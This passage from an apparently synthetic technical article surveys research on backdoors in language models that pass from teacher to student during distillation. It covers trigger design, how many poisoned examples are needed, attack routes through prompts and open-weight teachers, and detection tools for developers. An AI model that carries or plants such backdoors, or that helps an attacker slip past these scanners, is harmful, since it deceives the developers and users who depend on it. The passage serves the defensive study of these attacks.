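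So Mansurov and colleagues' result doesn't hold for all text, but exceptions would require unusual circumstances. The effect depended heavily on how the researchers used LoRA. When they applied it to all the model's layers at rank 8, rather than only the attention layers, the logit-distilled students answered in French at most 1% of the time. For the 90,000 lists, they had also kept only the half of the answers most typical of the backdoored teacher, which a developer who didn't know about the backdoor couldn't do. When they tried to pass on a different trait, skill at counting letters, from Qwen to an Nvidia model, the Nvidia student learned nothing. This route is therefore a concern mainly for developers whose model shares a base model with its teacher.

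### Triggers made of common words

Before these experiments, a reassuring explanation for why backdoors rarely survive distillation was that their triggers are rare. People who plant them choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident, so ordinary training data contains little or nothing that would teach a student the backdoor.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested this with six existing backdoored versions of Llama 2, which complied with harmful requests more often when the trigger was present. They trained the students by logit distillation on the Alpaca instructions. The teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of triggered requests, and the students with less than 6%. Five of the six teachers complied with at most 37%, so they had only a weak behaviour to pass on. The sixth complied with 93% and its student with 2%, which is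 better evidence that the backdoor didn't pass.

The researchers then built backdoors with triggers made of words common in popular distillation datasets. The teachers still behaved normally on most prompts and scored about as well as before on general benchmarks, but their students now showed the planted behaviour on up to about 60% of triggered prompts in the main experiments. The backdoor transferred more strongly when more training examples contained at least one of the trigger's words. The attacker didn't need to know exactly which dataset the student's developer would use, although a wrong guess often weakened the transfer.

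In one of these tests, a backdoored Llama 2 model from Meta taught a Mistral model, which then answered in French on 68.6% of triggered prompts and 3.3% of others. So a backdoor can pass between models with different bases if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. But the same pair failed to pass on a backdoor for complying with harmful requests. The Mistral student complied with 20.7% of these requests when the trigger was present and 21.1% when it was absent, so it had become less safe in general.

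De Muri and colleagues used logits throughout, so their results don't show that common-word triggers would pass through text. Mansurov and colleagues tested transfer through text with the same kind of trigger and got the 1.1% in the table.

The two studies got somewhat different results for rare triggers, which, with logits, passed at about 22% in one and less than 6% in the other. The studies planted different behaviours, which may explain the gap. The 22% result was for refusal, and a chat model already refuses some requests. The student might therefore learn to refuse a little more readily, so that any strange word in a prompt could set off a refusal. If so, some of the 22% doesn't come from a backdoor.

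### Students that refuse after any strange string

To tell a backdoor from general touchiness, a tester has to try strings that aren't the trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, did this with the trigger "tq" and six control strings of two letters, such as "zx" and "qv". They define a model's selectivity as

S = A − C,

where A is the share of prompts containing the exact trigger on which the model gives the planted refusal, and C is the average share for the six controls. A model that refuses only after "tq" scores 1. A model that refuses equally often after any of the strings scores 0, whether it refuses always or never.

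The researchers planted the backdoor in teacher models with 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The trigger appeared at a random place in the prompt for some teachers and always at the end for others. Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, and a smaller model from the same family trained on the teacher's answers and probabilities.

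The Qwen teachers trained with the trigger in random places refused 96% of prompts containing "tq" but also 51% of prompts containing one of the other strings, so S = 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so S = −0.03, and the students treated "tq" no differently from the other strings. Without those controls, the students' higher refusal rate with the trigger (16%) than on ordinary prompts (12%) might have looked like a weak backdoor.

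To find out what the teacher contributed, the researchers also trained students without one. These got the same 3,000 prompts, but with human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the planted refusal on the 150 triggered ones. Each figure below is the average selectivity over three runs:

| Family | Trigger position in training | Teacher | Its student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
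| Qwen | Random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen | End | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama | Random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama | End | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma | End | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the trigger came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples almost as well without a teacher as with one. So a developer who checks a teacher carefully and finds nothing wrong can still end up with a backdoored student if somebody has planted poisoned examples in the training set.

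Some students also had more precise backdoors than their teachers. The Qwen teachers that trained with the trigger at the end refused after almost any two letters, 99.5% of the time for "tq" and 99% for the controls. Their students refused 95% of the time for "tq" and 44% for the controls. The students learned the trigger from their own 150 examples, in which the refusal followed only "tq".

Testers saw the same pattern when they moved the trigger. Three Gemma teachers had trained only with the trigger at the end of the prompt, but they also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time when it appeared inside the prompt. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time when it appeared there, but 85% to 88% of the time when it came at the end. A tester who tried the trigger only inside the prompt would have greatly underestimated the students' backdoor.

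### When the teacher's text matters

The small Qwen students are the exception, because they couldn't learn the backdoor from the 150 examples unless a teacher had written the rest of the data. When the trigger came at the end, students without a teacher refused about 10% of triggered prompts. Students that trained only on the teacher's text refused 62%, and those that also trained on its probabilities refused 95%. The two text-only datasets contained the same refusals, so the difference between 10% and 62% must come from the 2,850 ordinary answers.

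Sumit and colleagues suggest that a Qwen student finds a Qwen teacher's writing easier to imitate than a person's, which may leave it more capacity for learning the few odd examples. The training losses are consistent with this, averaging 0.6 to 1.0 on the teachers' text and 1.9 to 2.1 on human text. They haven't tested this explanation by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style. If they are right, the teacher helped the student learn those examples without passing on anything about the backdoor, and a clean teacher from the same family might have helped just as much.

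Selectivity also depended on the number of triggered prompts. The Qwen students' selectivity was 0.01 with 60 triggered prompts and 0.51 with 150, and it hardly rose further with 300. Without any triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero for every family and trigger position.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems against transfer from ordinary prompts, even with logits, because the researchers counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, exact matching found nothing even in the student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts, so it could also have missed students here that refused in other words.

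The Qwen models also learned an ordinary sentence as a trigger, "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." The students refused 96% of prompts that ended with it, but they refused 56% of prompts that ended with other harmless sentences too, compared with 45% for the teachers. Testers are more likely to find an imprecise backdoor like this by accident.

### An ordinary task as the trigger

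Planted behaviour passes most easily through text when the trigger is something people ask for anyway. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), the attacker wanted a model to advertise a fictitious company called Gibble, but only when summarising product reviews. The researchers added 25 poisoned summaries to the 10,000 examples they used to fine-tune a Gemma teacher, then trained a smaller Gemma student on the teacher's text.

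The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither did so on other tasks. The paper calls the increase amplification, but each figure varied by 7 to 10 points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

The student's prompts contained the trigger without anyone planting it, because the developer wanted a model that could summarise reviews and 500 of its 5,000 prompts asked for that. At the teacher's rate, about 350 of the answers contained an advertisement, which gave the student plenty of examples to learn from. Someone reading the data could see the advertisements, but the summaries were otherwise good, and the automatic filters that the researchers tried didn't reliably catch the poisoned ones. The researchers report similar success with other planted habits, such as inserting phishing links or importing a dubious software library.

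This is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because anyone who asks for a review summary can trigger it. But a tester who checks the student on mathematics, chemistry and general conversation would find nothing wrong.

### How common a trigger must be

These results allow a rough estimate of which triggers could pass through the text in a real distillation campaign. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese labs. Nobody has reported a backdoor in Claude, but suppose it had one and a student needed 250 examples of the behaviour to learn it. The trigger would then have to occur in about one in 64,000 prompts.

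The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger came before gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 they did not. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the largest models trained on. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

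There are good reasons to think the number of poisoned examples needed can differ from 250. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents each contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, while a teacher's answer to a triggered prompt may differ from a normal one by a single line of code. Gibberish is also a crude behaviour, and a subtler one might take more examples to learn. On the other hand, developers usually distil late in training, when less clean data remains, and in Souly and colleagues' tests further clean training gradually weakened the backdoors. Sumit and colleagues' smallest student needed between 60 and 150 examples, and Chaudhari and colleagues' teacher needed no more than 25, though it went through its data ten times.

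The 16 million exchanges are also a total for three companies, so no single student trained on all of them. The table gives the required frequency for several collections, with 25 examples as a more pessimistic assumption:

| Collection | Exchanges | If 250 examples are needed | If 25 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs together | 16 million | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 640,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 520,000 |
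| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 1 in 13,600 | 1 in 136,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1 in 604,000 | 1 in 6 million |
| Alpaca dataset | 52,000 | 1 in 208 | 1 in 2,080 |

The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a trigger that occurs in one of every 64,000 prompts would produce 250 examples in less than six days.

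Many ordinary words are far more common than that. De Muri and colleagues counted 180 occurrences of "hello" in Alpaca, or about one in 290 instructions. At that rate, about 55,000 of 16 million prompts would contain "hello". A random string of eight letters is far less likely to appear. Even if every one of the 16 million prompts contained such a string, the chance that any of them was the right one would be about one in 13,000.

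The calculation assumes that the teacher always responds to the trigger and that the developer trains on every answer. A better version is

f = k / (N × a × u),

where f is the share of prompts that must contain the trigger, k is the number of examples needed, N is the number of exchanges, a is the share of triggered prompts on which the teacher shows the behaviour, and u is the share of exchanges that end up in the training set. With k = 250, N = 16 million, a = 70% and u = 10%, the trigger would have to occur in about one prompt out of 4,500. Nobody outside the labs knows u, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

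The choice of prompts matters just as much. A lab that wants Claude's programming skill sends it programming tasks. A software library that comes up in one in 100,000 ordinary conversations might come up in one in 1,000 programming tasks, and the lab would then collect thousands of examples that mention it.

If the backdoor passes in this way, its examples are in the training text, where the developer could in principle find them. Finding them would be easy if they were a few hundred refusals that all begin with the same sentence, but hard if they were a few hundred programs with the same small security hole.

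### Which developers are exposed

A developer that writes its own prompts, sends them to another company's closed model and trains on the answers is fairly well protected against a backdoor with a rare trigger. The answers would contain no examples of the backdoored behaviour, and the two companies usually don't share a base model. If the student picks up the teacher's name or phrases, that is little evidence that it also picked up a backdoor, because names and phrases appear in answers to ordinary prompts.

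The risk is higher when outsiders supply some of the prompts. A developer may take prompts from a public dataset or from its own customers. Anthropic says Xiaomi used its customers' prompts, replaying their sessions through Claude. Someone who knows about a backdoor in the teacher could submit prompts containing the trigger, and the teacher would write the harmful examples. An attacker who can insert whole conversations into the data doesn't need a backdoored teacher, as Sumit and colleagues showed with Llama and Gemma students. Transcripts bought from a proxy service are especially risky, since the buyer can't easily tell whether Claude wrote every answer.

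Triggers that are ordinary topics or phrases endanger even developers who write all their own prompts. A teacher's developer that wanted to harm a distiller could look at requests from accounts suspected of distillation and choose a frequent subject as the trigger. The distiller would then request poisoned answers without knowing it.

Collecting answers from several teachers would probably help less against a backdoor than against the untriggered bias in Phantom Transfer. That bias's strength depended on its share of the data, while the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. Other teachers' answers might still help if they included normal answers to the same triggered prompts, because the student would learn conflicting responses. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale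 Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes labs that already draw on several American models and check the outputs for defensive countermeasures. Such checks might catch a crude planted behaviour, but not one that never appears in the answers they examine.

Open-weight teachers are the most worrying case because anyone who runs one can train a student on its full probabilities. In these experiments, a backdoor passed between different base models without any triggered answers in the data only when the student was trained on full probabilities. The backdoor needn't come from the teacher's original developer, since anyone can download an open model, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name.

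Closed models that return the probabilities of a few top tokens fall in between. Dubiński and colleagues passed on their backdoor using only the top 32 tokens at each position, but their teacher and student shared a base model. None of these experiments tested the smaller number of tokens that a commercial API might provide.

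## What a developer can check before and after using another model's outputs

A team that wants to train on another model's outputs can protect itself best before training, when it can still choose the prompts and read the answers. After training, any backdoor in the student model appears only in response to a trigger, which the team may never think to try.

### Record where each example came from

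A useful minimum record for each example includes the teacher's exact version, the host that ran it, the full prompt with any system prompt, the temperature, the date and the filters the answer passed. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a study of synthetic speech data, recommends a similar list and adds a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if anyone alters the content. If one teacher later turns out to have a problem, the team can use these records to find that teacher's answers, remove them and retrain. The records alone won't show which examples caused a behaviour.

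Some open projects document their teachers well. The Allen Institute used a single model, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, to write all the synthetic tasks in OLMo 3's long-document data, and *Olmo 3* (2025) points to code that contains the exact prompts. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia released a collection of post-training datasets with that model, so outsiders can search the examples.

Records are much worse for data a team takes from others. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model trained on 464,092 examples to screen prompts for attacks. Its developers used a language model to generate text for 5,300 of them. About 38,000 more synthetic examples came from other people's datasets, and the paper doesn't name the models that generated them.

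*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from published reports. In every family except Alpaca, some sources were unknown. OLMo 3's map has 681 models, datasets and other sources, some eight steps away from the finished model. OLMo 3's developers avoided using Llama models directly because of Llama's licence. But they took prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, which included some that Llama 3.1 had rewritten for an earlier dataset, Big-Math.

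A developer can accidentally train a new model on the outputs of its own older one. Hong and colleagues found an example in Anthropic's technical report, which says that an early version of Claude 4 repeated Claude 3's hallucinations because Anthropic had collected Claude 3's outputs from the web. This is one of the few published cases of a model repeating a named teacher's mistakes, and Anthropic could identify the cause because it could search the training data.

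### Check what the licences allow

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a commercial lab may have to avoid training on them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute limited the teachers for OLMo 2 to models whose licences allowed their outputs to be used this way.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a different rule, which the developers of a Tamil language model set. They allowed Claude, GPT and Gemini to plan the work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations, but only open-weight models to write the assistant's replies. When they audited one version's fine-tuning data, they found two breaches. In one, Claude had rewritten 37 lines in the examples that taught the model its identity. The released model's data don't include those examples.

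The audit also shows how licence terms can get lost when people copy a dataset. The Tamil translation of Alpaca has a licence that permits commercial use, but the licence for the original Stanford data doesn't. Agaram's developers hold that a model trained on a dataset isn't a copy of it, but they acknowledge that the law is unsettled. Some licences address training directly. The licence for one text-recognition model they used classes any model trained substantially on its output as a derivative.

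Checking licences can keep a team out of court, but a dataset with a perfect licence can still contain poisoned examples.

### Control who writes the prompts

A team can write its own prompts or take them from public datasets and customers. Writing its own stops outsiders who know a trigger from inserting it, but these prompts are usually less varied than real requests.

If the team needs outside prompts, it can have a trusted model paraphrase them before sending them to the teacher. Paraphrasing should remove most triggers that are random strings, but a trigger that is an ordinary topic would survive. It also adds another model to the record, as Llama's rewriting did for OLMo 3. For sensitive topics, such as code that handles passwords, the team can get answers to the same prompts from a second teacher and have someone compare the two sets of answers.

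### Filter the answers, but keep what the filter removed

Most teams that document their filtering search for particular words or characters:

- *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes training on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers removed answers that revealed the teacher's identity and any that contained Chinese characters.
- Nvidia found that some teachers occasionally wrote as if they were speaking for a country or party. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the company deleted every example that matched patterns such as "our nation" or "our values".
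- For two sizes of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute removed instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, because it had noticed that models trained on them invented cutoff dates and opened answers with "As an AI language model".

These filters are easy to run and catch the most embarrassing text. But Nvidia's patterns would miss an answer that takes a government's side in neutral language, and removing Chinese characters doesn't remove a political position expressed in English.

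Filtering can also hide the evidence of inheritance. If a team deletes every answer containing "Claude" and then teaches the student its proper name, the student will probably identify itself correctly. Other inherited traits can remain, as the distress did in Conmy's experiment with Gemma.

The team should count names like "ChatGPT" and stock refusal phrases before deleting them, and keep the deleted examples. If "ChatGPT" appears thousands of times in data that supposedly came from an open model, the record of the data's source is wrong. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini suggest that when a teacher model behaves badly on a subject, replacing its answers with another teacher's is safer than deleting them.

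### Rewriting the answers, and whether to use probabilities

Having another model rewrite the answers can remove signals that a word filter misses, as the caveman English experiment showed. But few customers want an assistant that speaks caveman English, and ordinary paraphrasing was less reliable against Phantom Transfer. The model trained on the rewritten answers may also pick up the rewriting model's quirks. Rewriting may introduce errors into code or mathematics, so the team has to check those answers again.

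With an open-weight teacher, the team must also choose whether to train on text alone or add the teacher's probabilities. Probabilities are useful if the team has few examples, but in Mansurov and colleagues' main comparison they also passed on a backdoor that text alone did not. A team that can't vouch for an open teacher should start with text and add probabilities only if they improve the student a lot. Text alone still passes on anything that appears in ordinary answers, such as the advertisements for Gibble.

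### Ask for the student's name before teaching it one

After training the student on the teacher's outputs, the developer should ask it which model it is, using many phrasings in several languages and no system prompt. The developer should run this test before adding the examples that teach the student its proper name, because a later test would mostly measure how well those examples worked. The developer should also save this version of the student in case it needs investigating later.

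If the student consistently gives the name of a model that isn't in the record, the cause may be web text or a dataset with an undisclosed teacher. The team has copies of the student from before and after training, so it can investigate with Rawat and colleagues' test. The researchers accept a result only if two separate sets of prompts point to the same teacher and its lead over the next candidate is statistically significant in both.

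### How many clean answers are enough

The next check is to read a sample of the student's ordinary answers and look for behaviour the team doesn't want. If a behaviour appears in a share p of answers, the chance of missing it in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to 5%, the team needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3 divided by p.

| Share of answers with the behaviour | Clean answers needed to rule it out with 95% confidence |
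|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

About 300 clean answers are enough to rule out a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers or more. This holds only for prompts like the ones in the sample, and only if the checker recognises the behaviour every time. A checker who misses half the cases needs about 600 answers.

The calculation doesn't work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. If none of the prompts contain the trigger, p is zero and the team will miss the backdoor however many answers it reads. A backdoored student would be just as likely as a clean one to give a million clean answers, so those answers provide no evidence either way. Guessing the trigger doesn't help much. If it were a random string of eight letters and the team added a different guess to each prompt, the team would need about 200 billion prompts to reach 95% confidence.

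### Compare the teacher and student on the same inputs

A team that suspects a particular trigger can test for it directly by giving the teacher and the student the same prompts with the suspected trigger, with each of several control strings, and with nothing added. Sumit and colleagues used 120 instructions in eight versions and sampled eight answers to each, for 7,680 answers per model, which most teams can afford. They also recommend testing the trigger in more than one position in the prompt, because a student's backdoor may work only when the trigger is in the same position as in its training data.

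A backdoor can look precise or broad depending on which control sentences are used to test it. Backdoored Qwen teachers whose trigger was a sentence about the regulatory climate refused only about 7% of the time after control sentences about the reply, such as a request to be concise. They refused about 83% of the time after control sentences about outside circumstances, such as the weather on a trip. A team should therefore include some controls that resemble the suspected trigger and some that don't.

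If the student misbehaves, the team can check whether the teacher was responsible by training a comparison student without it, as Sumit and colleagues did and recommend. If both students respond to the trigger, the poisoned examples are enough to explain the backdoor, and replacing the teacher won't fix it. Their experiments took about 300 hours in total on single graphics cards, but their students had at most 3 billion parameters. A large developer could run the comparison on a small model first, but the result might not hold for larger models, because the smallest student in the experiments depended on its teacher in ways that the larger ones didn't.

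### Searching for an unknown trigger

Several tools published in 2026 look for triggers that nobody has guessed. The best documented is Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out pieces of its poisoned data, including the trigger.
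2. It collects the strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and measures whether the model largely ignores the string while processing the rest of the prompt, becomes unusually certain of its next words, and departs from its normal answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true rate could be as high as 23%. It doesn't need the exact trigger. In one very small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

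The scanner works less well when the planted behaviour varies from one answer to the next, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using it alongside other defences. The memorised text may also rarely appear in samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports drawing 512 samples, with no prompt, from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with a fictional franchise, and only one sample related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger based on meaning leaks less than a fixed string, though it wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which starts from the chat formatting and varies the sampling settings.

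The simplest alternative is to try every token. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each one on about 150 prompts. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one and instead found general jailbreaks.

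Those figures are close to a best case, because the researchers put the trigger on the list, knew where in the prompt it belonged, and knew which bad behaviour to look for. Even so, one search requires about 3.6 million answers from the model, and trying every ordered pair of the same tokens would require about 86 billion. A first-place ranking can also be meaningless. In one Qwen model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also made it call harmful messages safe.

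Hughes and colleagues found a warning sign that takes less work to check. The backdoored models' average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of clean models', but their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 points. A team needs a similar model trained without the poisoned data to notice this difference, which is another reason to train a comparison student.

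A third approach examines how fine-tuning changed the model's parameters, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first out of a vocabulary of 49,152. An attacker who knows the method can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor. This is a serious weakness when a team scans a downloaded teacher, since the attacker may have trained it. It should matter less when the team scans its own student, because an attacker who controls only the teacher's answers can't add this suppression to the student's training.

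Triggers based on meaning are still hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover them when they already knew the planted behaviour, but their methods worked only on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

If the trigger is a whole task, such as summarising reviews, there may be no trigger string to search for. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) instead compares a fine-tuned model with its base across 141 tasks and picks the three on which their word predictions differ most. For each of those tasks, it looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the base model's. The paper reports that, in tests on 216 poisoned models, the method worked better the more strongly the poisoning had affected the model, with few false alarms. The method could catch advertisements for Gibble, but it would probably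 miss a security hole that the model writes differently each time.

### What a closed teacher makes impossible

If the teacher is available only through an API, the team can't run Microsoft's scanner on it or examine its parameters.

The team can still compare the teacher and student on the same inputs, but the provider may change or withdraw the teacher before the student is ready. The team should therefore collect the teacher's answers to its control prompts at the same time as the training data. Even then, some of the refusals may come from the provider's filters rather than the teacher, and a hidden instruction added only to the team's requests would be hard to notice.

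If the teacher is closed, the team should put most of its effort into choosing the prompts and testing the student. It can still run every test on the student, including the scanners, because it has the student's weights.
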